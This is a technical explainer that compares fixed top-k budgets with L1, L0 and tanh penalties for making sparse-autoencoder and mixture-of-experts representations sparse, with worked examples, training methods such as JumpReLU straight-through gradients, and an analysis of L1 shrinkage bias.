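# Fixed budgets and penalties as ways of making learned representations sparse

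## What are the two ways of making a representation sparse?

A sparse representation describes each input with a few active units out of many. A unit is a number that a network computes from its input, and it is active when that number is not zero. Ordinary training does not guarantee that only a few units are active, so engineers who need sparsity build it in, in one of two ways. A fixed budget keeps the k strongest units for each input and sets the rest to zero. A penalty does not fix the number of active units, but adds a term to the training objective that training can reduce by using fewer or weaker units.

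The choice arises in sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to break a language model's internal state into parts that a person can recognise. It also arises in mixture-of-experts layers, which builders of large models use to run only a fraction of the network on each piece of text.

### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents every token by a list of numbers called the activation vector. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the list has 768 entries. Single entries are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated properties of the text. Interpretability researchers, who try to make AI more legible (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI safety*), therefore often look for directions in the space of activation vectors instead. They assume that an activation vector is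 roughly a sum of such directions, each multiplied by how strongly some property is present. A property represented in this way is called a feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives being written in French and mentioning a dog as examples.

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, some of their directions must overlap, and a reading along one picks up traces of others. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, in which two features share a single number. The first feature adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1. If each occurs independently on 5% of inputs, they occur together and cancel out on 0.25% of inputs. On all other inputs, the number's sign shows which feature is present, if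 either is. A readout through a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, then recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature, while the best purely linear readout recovers half of it however rare the features are. The features can share a number only because they seldom occur together, and a method for recovering them can exploit this by looking for explanations with few active parts.

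### The sparse autoencoder and the mixture-of-experts layer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that rebuilds a model's activation vector from a few active units out of a large set. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the common version as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

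The first equation is the encoder. It takes the activation vector $x$ and computes a much longer list $z$, whose entries are zero or positive. The second is the decoder, which builds the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ by adding up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each scaled by the matching entry of $z$; the $b$ terms are learned offsets. One hidden unit, with its activation value and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is a latent. The column is the latent's decoder direction, and the whole set of columns is the dictionary. Training minimises the loss

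$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

in which the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on activity, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. In the fixed-budget version the encoder keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone.

Because a dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, countless combinations of latents could rebuild the same vector equally well. Sparsity selects among them. The selected latents may or may not correspond to features of the model, and the size of the dictionary does not show whether they do. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4, but they chose that number, so it is not a count of GPT-4's features.

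A mixture-of-experts layer applies a budget to whole sub-networks. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes a form in which parallel networks, called experts, replace the feed-forward block of a language-model layer. A router computes a score for each expert from the token's activation vector. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), runs 8 of the 128 experts in each layer and so uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token.

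### A limit on the count, or a price on activity

L0 and L1 are two common measures of how active a representation $z$ is. L0, written $\|z\|_0$, is the number of nonzero entries in $z$, and L1, written $\|z\|_1$, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The list (5, 3, 0, 0) has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 8. Doubling every entry leaves L0 at 2 but raises L1 to 16. Most of the differences between the two penalties arise because L1 depends on the size of the nonzero entries and L0 does not. When researchers quote the L0 of an SAE without specifying an input, they mean the average over many inputs.

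Let $D$ be the dictionary and leave the offsets aside. Sparsity as a constraint is then the problem

$$\min_z\ \tfrac12\|x - Dz\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z\|_0 \le k,$$

and sparsity as a price is the problem

$$\min_z\ \tfrac12\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\,P(z),$$

where $P(z)$ is either $\|z\|_0$ or $\|z\|_1$. With an L0 penalty, $\lambda$ has a plain meaning: it is the reduction in (halved) squared error that a latent must bring to earn its place. With an L1 penalty, $\lambda$ is the charge for each unit of activation, so a strong latent costs more than a weak one.

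People who want few active latents may still penalise the size of the activations, because the count is hard to optimise directly. A latent's contribution to the count jumps from 0 to 1 when it switches on and stays flat after that, so it provides no useful gradient for ordinary gradient-based training. Finding the best k latents exactly is a combinatorial problem, and Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that it is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance of it efficiently. L1 is continuous and convex, so it is much easier to minimise. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a test suite for SAEs, treat L0 (the count) as the measure of sparsity. They describe the L1 objective as an approximation to L0 and the top-k rule as a way of enforcing it directly.

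### The three selection rules

All three problems have short exact solutions when the dictionary is orthonormal, meaning that its directions have length one and are mutually perpendicular. Let $a_i$ be the component of the input along direction $i$, and suppose that no $a_i$ is negative, as with the latents of an SAE. The halved squared error then splits into separate terms $\tfrac12(a_i - z_i)^2$, one for each latent, and the best $z$ can be found by simple comparison.

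- **Top-k.** Dropping latent $i$ costs $\tfrac12 a_i^2$, so the cheapest latents to drop are the smallest. The solution keeps the k largest values unchanged.
- **L1.** Setting the slope of $\tfrac12(a_i - z_i)^2 + \lambda z_i$ to zero gives $z_i = a_i - \lambda$. The solution subtracts $\lambda$ from every value and replaces negative results by zero.
- **L0.** Keeping latent $i$ costs $\lambda$ and dropping it costs $\tfrac12 a_i^2$. The solution keeps a value, unchanged, if it exceeds $\sqrt{2\lambda}$.

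Statisticians call the L1 rule soft thresholding and the L0 rule hard thresholding. Ryan Tibshirani's lecture notes, *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, give both with these cutoffs. *AbsTopK* (2025) derives the non-negative versions and connects them to SAE designs. The L1 rule is a shifted ReLU, and the L0 rule is the JumpReLU, an activation function that passes a value unchanged above a threshold and outputs zero below it. The cutoffs depend on the factor of one half, which matters when comparing values of $\lambda$. Without it, as in the loss that Gao and colleagues use, the cutoffs become $\lambda/2$ and $\sqrt{\lambda}$.

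An example with four latents shows the differences. The budget is k = 2, the L1 penalty coefficient is 1 and the L0 penalty coefficient is 0.5. The L0 cutoff is then $\sqrt{2 \times 0.5} = 1$, the same as the L1 cutoff, so with these coefficients the two penalties always select the same latents and differ only in the values they return.

| Components of the input | Top-k (k = 2) | L1 (λ = 1) | L0 (λ = 0.5) |
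|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 0.8, 0.2 | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 5, 3, 0, 0 |
| 1.2, 1.1, 1.05, 0.9 | 1.2, 1.1, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.05, 0 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

On the first input, all three rules select the same latents, but the L1 rule returns 4 and 2 where the true components are 5 and 3. This is shrinkage, the systematic underestimation of activation values under a penalty on their size. Here it reduces the stronger latent by a fifth and the weaker one by a third.

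The second input has four components of nearly equal strength. The budget keeps the component at 1.1 but discards the one at 1.05, which is almost the same. The budget's halved squared error is 0.96, compared with 0.41 for the L0 rule, which keeps three components. The L1 rule also keeps three but shrinks them almost to nothing, and its error of 1.91 is the largest of the three.

The third input has no strong values. Both penalties return all zeros, while the budget must keep two values, so it keeps 0.3 and one of the two values tied at 0.1. If those values are noise, an analyst sees two active latents on an input that contains neither property. But if small values carry meaning in this model, keeping them would be correct, and the penalties would have removed real information.

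These rules describe the exact solutions, which an SAE only approximates. Chaudhry and colleagues interpret training with an L1 penalty as teaching the encoder to predict, in a single pass, the answer that a full minimisation would give. The penalty is applied only during training, and afterwards its effects remain only in the weights. A top-k rule is part of the encoder, so it applies to every input both during and after training.

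### One price for all inputs, or one count

We can also work out which L0 penalty per active latent would have left exactly two latents active on each input. For the first input, any penalty between 0.32 and 4.5 would work, since these are half the squares of 0.8 and 3. For the second, the penalty must lie between 0.551 and 0.605. For the third, it must be exactly 0.005, where keeping a tied latent reduces the error by as much as it adds in penalty. No single penalty yields two active latents on all three inputs. A per-input budget is therefore equivalent to a penalty that varies by input, rising with the strength of the input's activations.

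A penalty instead applies the same threshold to every input and lets the number of active latents vary, here from 2 to 3 to 0. A latent with a value of 1.05 passes the L0 cutoff on any input. Under the budget, whether it is kept depends on the other latents' values. It would be dropped on the first input, where two latents are far stronger, but would rank first on the third. Shi and colleagues describe this dependence as a coupling between latents, which ReLU and JumpReLU encoders do not have.

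A penalty controls sparsity only indirectly. Someone who wants an average of 50 active latents can set k = 50 in a top-k SAE, but with a penalty they have to find the right $\lambda$ by trial and error. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) calls this a major drawback of the L0 penalty in JumpReLU SAEs, because reaching a particular sparsity takes a lot of tuning.

### Counts that no price can reach

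If the dictionary is orthonormal and there are no ties, some penalty per active latent will produce any chosen number of active latents on a given input. Each additional latent reduces the error by less than the one before, so a penalty between the kth and (k+1)th reductions selects exactly k latents. This can fail when the dictionary's directions overlap.

Suppose two latents have directions of length one at an angle of 120 degrees, and the input is the sum of these directions, so that both latents truly have the value 1. The sum also has length one, so the halved squared error is 0.5 with no latent active. A single active latent lowers the error most at the value 0.5, where the error is 0.375, and with both latents active the error is zero. The first latent therefore reduces the error by 0.125 and the second by a further 0.375. With an L0 penalty, the total losses for zero, one and two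 active latents are 0.5, $0.375 + \lambda$ and $2\lambda$. One active latent beats none only if $\lambda$ is below 0.125, and beats two only if $\lambda$ is above 0.375, so no value of $\lambda$ makes one active latent the best choice. As $\lambda$ rises past 0.25, the solution jumps from two active latents to none, while a budget of k = 1 gives a solution with one latent active at 0.5.

Soussen, Idier and colleagues (2014) describe the general situation in *Homotopy based algorithms for $\ell_0$-regularized least-squares*. On a plot of the smallest achievable error against the number of active units, an L0 penalty can reach only the points on the lower convex envelope, the outline of a string pulled tight from below. Every solution of the L0-penalized problem therefore also solves a budgeted problem, but the converse is false. With L1, every limit on the total size of the activations has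 a penalty weight that gives the same solution, although, as Ryan Tibshirani notes, the correspondence between limit and weight depends on the data.

For SAEs, the missing counts probably matter less than the mathematics suggests. The count for each input jumps, but different inputs jump at different values of $\lambda$, so the average over many thousands of tokens can still change almost smoothly with $\lambda$.

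Overlap between directions also causes problems for a fixed budget. Picking the k largest components is the exact solution only when the directions are perpendicular; otherwise each component contains some interference from the others. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the rule still finds the right latents if $k\mu$ is at most half the ratio of the smallest true value to the largest, where $\mu$ is the largest overlap between any two directions. This is a demanding condition. A classical bound, which Shi and colleagues attribute to Welch, implies that among 32,768 directions in 768 dimensions some pair must overlap by at least 0.036. Even if all true values were equal, the guarantee would then hold only up to k = 14, though the rule may still work for larger k.

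### Origins

Both approaches are older than the study of language models. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, represented small patches of nature photographs as sums of learned patterns, and minimised the reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times a penalty on the activity. They tried three penalties, including the absolute value, with similar results. The learned patterns resembled the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex, which are localised and respond to edges of a particular orientation. In the same year Robert Tibshirani, in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, brought the sum of absolute values into statistical regression, first as a limit on the sum and then as a penalty. On data from prostate cancer patients, the lasso and the older method of choosing the best subset picked the same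 three predictors out of eight. The lasso coefficients were smaller than those of the full regression, while the best-subset coefficients tended to be larger. Tibshirani also warned that small changes in the data can make subset selection produce very different models, because it either keeps a predictor or drops it. The fixed-budget SAE goes back to the k-sparse autoencoder of Makhzani and Frey, who objected that some penalties then in use made each hidden unit active on few training examples without guaranteeing that any given example had few active units. Their autoencoder kept the k largest hidden values and had no other nonlinearity. On images of handwritten digits and of toys, its features led to better classification than those of several established methods. In 2024 Gao and colleagues used the same rule in autoencoders trained on GPT-4 activations.

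## How can a network be trained through a hard selection or a count of active units?

Gradient descent calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires a loss that changes smoothly, but a count of active latents changes in jumps. If a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 1 and a value of 1.2 on some input, raising the threshold to 1.01, or even to 1.19, changes neither the count nor the reconstruction. At 1.2 the latent switches off, so the count falls by one and the reconstruction loses the latent's whole contribution. The gradient on this input therefore gives no information about which way to move the threshold.

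Hard selections and counts change in jumps, so sparse training has to work around their lack of a useful gradient. Top-k training computes gradients as though the selection were fixed. L1 and tanh penalties replace the count with a quantity that has a useful gradient. Random gates and JumpReLU training keep the count but use the gradient of its average, which is smooth. The average is over random draws for random gates and over many inputs for JumpReLU.

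### Gradients through top-k

The encoder of a top-k SAE computes a value for every latent, called its pre-activation, and only the k largest reach the decoder. Makhzani and Frey propagate the error back only through the k selected units. Once the selection is made, their network is linear, so the gradients for those units are exact. The other units receive no gradient. With 32,768 latents and k = 32, the reconstruction error on one token supplies gradients to 32 latents and none to the other 32,736.

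The gradient leaves out the effect of a weight change on the ranking. Suppose k = 1 and two latents with perpendicular directions of length one have pre-activations of 1.01 and 1.00. A small update that raises the second to 1.02 makes them swap ranks. The first latent then drops from 1.01 to zero, the second rises from zero to 1.02, and the reconstruction moves by about 1.4. If the encoder reads the components of the input correctly, the error barely changes, because dropping either of two nearly equal components adds about the same error. If the directions overlap or the encoder misreads a component, the error can jump too, and the gradient just before the swap doesn't reflect that jump. Such jumps evidently don't prevent training from working, since Gao and colleagues used this rule to train a 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4.

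A small k causes more trouble early in training. Makhzani and Frey noticed that with k = 15 on handwritten digits, the first passes through the data assigned individual hidden units to groups of similar images. Later passes kept selecting and strengthening the same units, while the others never changed. They fixed this by starting at k = 100, which gives every unit a good chance of being selected, and lowering k steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

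For most of training, *SoftSAE* (2026) multiplies each latent by a smoothly varying weight that approximates a yes-or-no choice, so gradients can pass through the selection. The final phase uses a hard top-k rule instead, so that the SAE adapts to the rule it will use after training.

Plain top-k training has no sparsity penalty to balance against the reconstruction error, and the number of active units (L0) equals k from the first step. Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU to rule out negative activations, but it makes no visible difference to training because the k largest values are almost always positive.

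### The constant pull of L1

The absolute value has a slope of 1 at every positive number, so an L1 penalty adds the same amount, $\lambda$, to the gradient of every active latent, whether its value is 0.1 or 10. If the latent is useful, the reconstruction error pushes in the opposite direction. When a latent contributes little, the penalty outweighs the reconstruction error and the latent's value falls to zero, with a nonzero gradient at every point on the way. The penalty pushes down equally on strong, useful latents, which causes shrinkage.

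L1 training must also control the length of the decoder directions. Suppose a latent has the value 4 and a decoder direction of length 1. If training divides its encoder weights and offset by 100 and multiplies its decoder direction by 100, the value becomes 0.04 and the reconstruction stays the same. The L1 penalty falls from $4\lambda$ to $0.04\lambda$, although no latent has switched off. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead* that training could reduce the penalty without limit this way without making anything sparser.

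The usual remedy is to hold every decoder direction at length one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) for April, a set of informal notes by the AI company's interpretability team, instead put the lengths into the penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_i |z_i|\,\|d_i\|_2,$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. The charge in the example is now $4\lambda$ before and after the rescaling. The team considered this its most important change since its 2023 method. It also raised $\lambda$ gradually from zero over the first 5% of training. A count ignores scale, so an L0 penalty does not strictly need either remedy. Rajamanoharan and colleagues fixed the lengths in their JumpReLU SAEs anyway, and later found that removing the constraint left the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction unchanged.

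With L1, the number of active latents is a by-product of $\lambda$. Anthropic trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on two small language models, after scaling the activations so that a given $\lambda$ would mean the same thing across models. The resulting L0 still depended heavily on where in the model the activations came from:

| λ | Feed-forward block, one-layer model | Feed-forward block, four-layer model | Residual stream, four-layer model |
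|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 264 | 82 |
| 5 | 39 | 70 | 33 |
| 10 | 20 | 26 | 9 |

The residual stream is the activation vector that each layer reads and adds to. Even at a single location, L0 could change while the loss hardly did. In some cases, training for twice as long with half as many latents cut L0 by 30% but changed the squared error and the L1 total by less than 1%.

### Random gates

An early way to train on the count itself was to make it random. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) did this for a network's weights rather than its activations, but the count of nonzero weights is also flat almost everywhere. The method multiplies the weights by random gates, so that a gate of zero removes a weight, and penalizes the expected number of nonzero gates, which is the sum of each gate's probability of being nonzero. These probabilities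 can change smoothly, so the expected count has a useful gradient even though the count in any single draw does not.

The gate must be able to reach exactly zero and still depend smoothly on a learned parameter $\varphi$. With the constants that *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) takes from Louizos and colleagues, the construction is

$$s = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\tfrac{3}{2}\log\frac{\varphi\,U}{1-U}\right), \qquad \text{gate} = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big),$$

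where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The variable $s$ always lies strictly between 0 and 1. Stretching it to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and cutting off both ends gives the values 0 and 1 a positive probability. At $\varphi = 1$ the gate is exactly 0 in about 17% of draws, exactly 1 in another 17%, and somewhere between in the rest. Lowering $\varphi$ closes it more often.

The drawback is that the network's output is random during training, so the loss has to be estimated from samples. JumpReLU training also uses an expected count of active units, but it needs no artificial noise because the inputs already vary.

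### JumpReLU and the straight-through gradient

A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent $i$ its own learned threshold $\theta_i$, and the latent is active when its pre-activation $\pi_i$ exceeds that threshold. Unlike a shifted ReLU, this separates whether a latent is active from how active it is. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the SAE to minimize the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the number of active latents.

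On a single input this loss is flat in $\theta_i$, as in the example at the start of the section. Now consider a small rise in the threshold over millions of inputs. Almost all of them are unaffected. On the few whose pre-activation lies between the old threshold and the new one, the latent switches off, which usually raises the reconstruction error and always saves $\lambda$. Averaged over the data, these small changes add up to a smooth curve, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive its slope:

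$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\,\theta_i\, d_i\cdot(x - \hat{x}).$$

Here $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, which reflects how often the latent is borderline. $I_i$ measures how much a borderline activation reduces the error. Gradient descent lowers the threshold when the average reduction is more than $\lambda$, because the slope is then positive, and raises it when the reduction is less.

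The orthonormal dictionary of the previous section provides a check. The derivation treats a latent exactly at its threshold as half active, so half of its component, $\theta_i/2$, is missing from the reconstruction. Then $I_i = 2\theta_i \cdot \theta_i/2 = \theta_i^2$, and the slope is zero at $\theta_i = \sqrt{\lambda}$, the hard-thresholding cutoff for a loss without the factor of one half. When directions overlap, other latents may already cover part of the same component. Activating a latent at its threshold then reduces the error by less, so the threshold ends up higher. A separate threshold for each latent can therefore be useful even though $\lambda$ is the same for all latents.

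The formula refers to inputs whose pre-activation exactly equals the threshold, but a batch of data will almost never contain one. Training therefore uses inputs whose pre-activation is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold, where $\varepsilon$ is a bandwidth. It averages $I_i - \lambda$ over the whole batch, counting all other inputs as zero, and divides by $\varepsilon$. This method is called kernel density estimation.

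In code, the same calculation is a straight-through estimator, which uses the true step function in the forward pass and an invented slope in the backward pass. Inside the window, the invented slope with respect to the threshold is $-1/\varepsilon$ for the count and $-\theta_i/\varepsilon$ for the activation. Outside the window, both are zero. Straight-through estimators often have little justification beyond working in practice, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that these slopes yield exactly the kernel estimate of the expected loss's gradient.

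A narrow bandwidth makes the estimate noisy because few inputs fall in the window, while a wide one biases it by including inputs that are not really borderline. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.001$, for activation vectors scaled to a mean squared length of one, and batches of 4,096 tokens. If the density at a latent's threshold is 1, such a window contains about four tokens per batch. At a density of 0.01, it contains one token in about 25 batches, and the threshold gets no signal in between. Triangular and Gaussian windows gave similar results to the rectangular one.

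The sparsity term adjusts only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights are trained only on the reconstruction error, as in top-k, so no penalty shrinks the strong activations. On activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B, the method reconstructed at least as well as top-k at the same L0.

### A smooth penalty that approximates a count

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) keep the JumpReLU activation and the learned thresholds but replace the L0 penalty with

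$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\!\big(4\,|z_i|\,\|d_i\|_2\big).$$

Tanh starts at 0, climbs steeply and levels off at 1. With a decoder direction of length one, an activation of 0.05 adds $0.20\lambda$ to the penalty, one of 0.25 adds $0.76\lambda$, and anything above 1 adds almost the full $\lambda$. For latents well above zero, the sum is therefore close to a count. The penalty's slope is $4\lambda$ near zero, about $1.7\lambda$ at 0.25 and only $0.005\lambda$ at 1, so it shrinks weak activations much as L1 does but has almost no effect on strong ones.

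Anthropic had earlier tried and abandoned a tanh penalty on SAEs with an ordinary ReLU. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) for February report that the penalty improved the trade-off between L0 and the language model's performance, often by a wide margin. But it also produced many latents that were active very often, some on more than 10% of inputs, and these SAEs were much harder to interpret. The problem persisted across a wide range of settings and several changes of architecture. The 2025 notes do not test each part of the new recipe, so it remains unclear whether the learned thresholds fix the problem.

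Two other changes probably matter as much as the shape of the penalty. The gradient of the sparsity term now reaches all the weights, so the encoder can learn to make weak activations even weaker. The window around the threshold is also far wider. Anthropic uses $\varepsilon = 2$ for activation vectors with an average length of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of entries. For Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 entries, that length is 48, so relative to the input the window is about 40 times as wide as the one in *Jumping Ahead*. Many more tokens then contribute to each update, but the bias increases. The coefficient $\lambda$ rises from zero throughout training, and another small term keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive.

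### Reaching a chosen number of active latents

A main argument for top-k has been that it directly controls L0, the number of active units. Penalty methods can now target a chosen L0 too, either by changing the loss or by adjusting the penalty coefficient during training.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried the first approach in 2024, by replacing the L0 penalty with

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|z\|_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2.$$

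The same straight-through gradients apply. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the trained SAEs came close to their targets and reconstructed about as well as SAEs with the ordinary L0 penalty. In this form, however, the loss applies to each input separately. With a target of 50, an input with 20 active latents and one with 80 each receive a penalty of $0.36\lambda$, even though they average 50. The penalty therefore discourages variation between inputs, somewhat like a fixed budget.

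Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, apply the target to the average instead. They start from a trained SAE, replace its activation function with a learned ratio of two polynomials, and continue training, aiming to keep the original L0. They approximate the count with a sum of steep sigmoids, one per latent. This soft count has a gradient everywhere but can differ from the true count. In one version it was between 190 and 209 when 160 latents were active, which pushed the SAE to become too sparse. In another run, almost every latent became active on strongly negative pre-activations while the soft count still matched the target, and they needed an extra penalty to prevent this. After training, they measure the true L0 and, if it is more than 1% off, correct the target and train again, up to three times. Most of their SAEs ended within 1% of the intended L0,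 and the rest were up to 5% sparser than intended.

The second approach leaves the penalty as it is and adjusts its coefficient with a controller, much as a thermostat adjusts heating. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark of artificial activations with known features, needed SAEs of different types with equal L0 for a fair comparison. After each batch, their controller updates a running average $\bar\ell$ of L0 and compares it with the target $\ell^*$. If the average is too high, it multiplies the coefficient by $1 + \Delta$, and if too low, by $1 - \Delta$, with

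$$\Delta = 0.0003\; g \tanh\!\left(10\,\frac{|\bar\ell - \ell^*|}{\ell^*}\right).$$

The factor $g$ is normally 1 but drops to 0.01 when L0 is moving towards the target, which prevents overshooting. Suppose the target is 25 and L0 stays at 30. Then $\Delta$ is about 0.00029, and the coefficient grows by a third over 1,000 batches. If L0 is falling, the coefficient grows by only about 0.3% over the same number of batches. The training runs last nearly 200,000 batches, which gives the controller ample time to settle. The same controller was used for both L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, at targets from 15 to 45.

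Reaching a particular sparsity with a JumpReLU SAE therefore takes much less tuning than it used to. Top-k is still simpler, because it needs neither a controller with its own gains and limits nor a second training run to correct the first. It also gives the exact count on every input. An analyst who only needs a given average count can now use either kind of method.

### Tuning effort and computing cost

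Hitting a target helps little if the SAE takes very long to respond to its penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that their default threshold and bandwidth carry over well to other models and layers, but they trained each SAE on 8 billion tokens. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that in shorter runs with the original method, L0 barely fell, and raising the coefficient seemed to have no effect until about a billion tokens. Successful training took around 2 billion, and the method never worked on small artificial datasets. The narrow window is a plausible cause, since it leaves most thresholds without a signal on most batches. With Anthropic's recipe, L0 responded to the coefficient much as it does in L1 training, and far fewer tokens were enough. This is one practitioner's experience and not a controlled comparison, but it would explain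 why many people preferred BatchTopK, which applies the budget to a whole batch and is, according to the post, much easier to train.

L0 can respond quickly to the coefficient and still be hard to predict. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used Anthropic's recipe on artificial data in which 11 features were active on average, and L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of coefficients. This makes it hard to reach a different L0 by adjusting the coefficient.

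Penalties require slightly less computation at each step. A ReLU or JumpReLU treats every latent separately, while top-k has to find the largest values among all latents for every token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' SAEs had about 131,000 latents, and for their top-k SAEs they used an approximate search that was much faster than the exact one and gave similar results. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, most of the time in each step went into running the language model to produce activations. When that is the case, the number of training runs affects the total time more than sorting does. One fine-tuning run on Gemma 2 2B took them about 22 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, but repeating runs to correct L0 could bring the total to an hour and a half.

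## Why does an L1 penalty shrink activations, and what does that do to an analysis?

Lowering an activation value slightly below its true level adds almost nothing to the reconstruction error, but under an L1 penalty it always saves something. The value that minimises the loss is therefore too low. To see by how much, take a single latent whose decoder direction has length one and overlaps with no other. If the true component of the input is $a$, the loss is

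$$\tfrac12(a - z)^2 + \lambda z .$$

Lowering $z$ from $a$ by $\delta$ raises the error by $\tfrac12\delta^2$ and reduces the penalty by $\lambda\delta$. With $\lambda = 1$, lowering $z$ by 0.1 adds 0.005 to the error and takes 0.1 off the penalty. As $\delta$ grows, the error rises at a rate of $\delta$ while the penalty falls at a constant rate of $\lambda$, so the loss stops falling at $\delta = \lambda$. This gives the soft threshold, $z = a - \lambda$ if $a$ exceeds $\lambda$ and zero otherwise.

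The amount of shrinkage doesn't depend on the true value $a$. A penalty that reduces a latent from 100 to 99 also reduces one from 2 to 1, which is a 1% error in the first case and a 50% error in the second. More data or longer training can't remove this bias, because the training loss is lowest at the shrunken value.

For any smooth penalty $P(z)$, the same argument gives $a - z = \lambda P'(z)$, so the bias is $\lambda$ times the slope of the penalty. The bias is constant under L1, approaches zero at large values under the tanh penalty, and grows with the value under a penalty on $z^2$. Under L1, $\lambda$ is both the cutoff for weak latents and the amount subtracted from strong ones, so removing interference of up to 1 also subtracts 1 from every latent that remains.

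### Overlapping directions

In a real dictionary the directions overlap, and the loss per latent is no longer the same. Let $G$ be the table of inner products between the directions of the active latents. At the minimum of the L1 problem, the active values are

$$z = z_{\text{fit}} - \lambda\, G^{-1}\mathbf{1},$$

where $z_{\text{fit}}$ holds the values that would reconstruct the input best with the same latents and no penalty, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. For perpendicular directions this is the soft threshold again. For two latents whose directions have cosine $c$, each loses $\lambda/(1+c)$. That is $0.67\lambda$ at a cosine of 0.5 and $2\lambda$ at −0.5.

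With three latents, the penalty can even activate a latent whose feature is absent. Suppose an input contains two features with perpendicular directions, each at the value 5. The dictionary also has a third latent, whose direction lies between the other two at a cosine of 0.6 to each. With $\lambda = 1$, the L1 solution is 3.57, 3.57 and 0.71. One unit of the third latent supplies 0.6 units along each of the other directions, 1.2 in total, but is penalized as only one unit. Reducing $\lambda$ shrinks the false activation, which equals $0.71\lambda$, but never removes it. An L0 penalty gives the correct 5, 5 and 0 for any $\lambda$ below 7.

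Statisticians call the condition that rules out such cases the irrepresentability condition. It requires, roughly, that no inactive direction can replace the active ones with too small an L1 penalty. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that a dictionary with many more directions than dimensions necessarily violates this condition, and that L1 training then suppresses true values to keep correlated latents switched off.

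When the dictionary is learned, training can also lower the penalty by changing the decoder directions. Suppose two features with perpendicular directions usually occur together, each at the value 1. Separate latents incur a penalty of $2\lambda$, whereas one latent pointing at their sum incurs only $1.41\lambda$. Longer decoder directions could also make up for small activation values, but the usual constraint on their length prevents this. The encoder also only approximates the exact minimum. For these reasons, the formula predicts the sign of the average bias in a trained SAE, but its size has to be measured.

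### Measuring the bias

Gao and colleagues measured this shrinkage by running the encoder, recording which latents were active, and then adjusting only the values of those latents to minimise the squared error, without letting any go negative. In ReLU autoencoders trained with L1, the values rose on average. In top-k autoencoders, they changed less and showed no tendency to rise. The refitted values improved the reconstruction and the language model's next-token predictions for both kinds of autoencoder.

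Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy network that compresses 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions. Each of the two SAEs had 128 latents, about four of which were active on a typical input.

| | Active latents | Change in mean active value | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.23 | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| Top-k | 4.00 | −0.05% | 64.8% |

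In the top-k row, refitting removed almost two thirds of the error but hardly changed the average value, so the encoder must have set some values too high and others too low. A fall in error is therefore not by itself evidence of shrinkage. A single pass through an encoder is imprecise under either method, and only the average increase in values after refitting under L1 points to the penalty.

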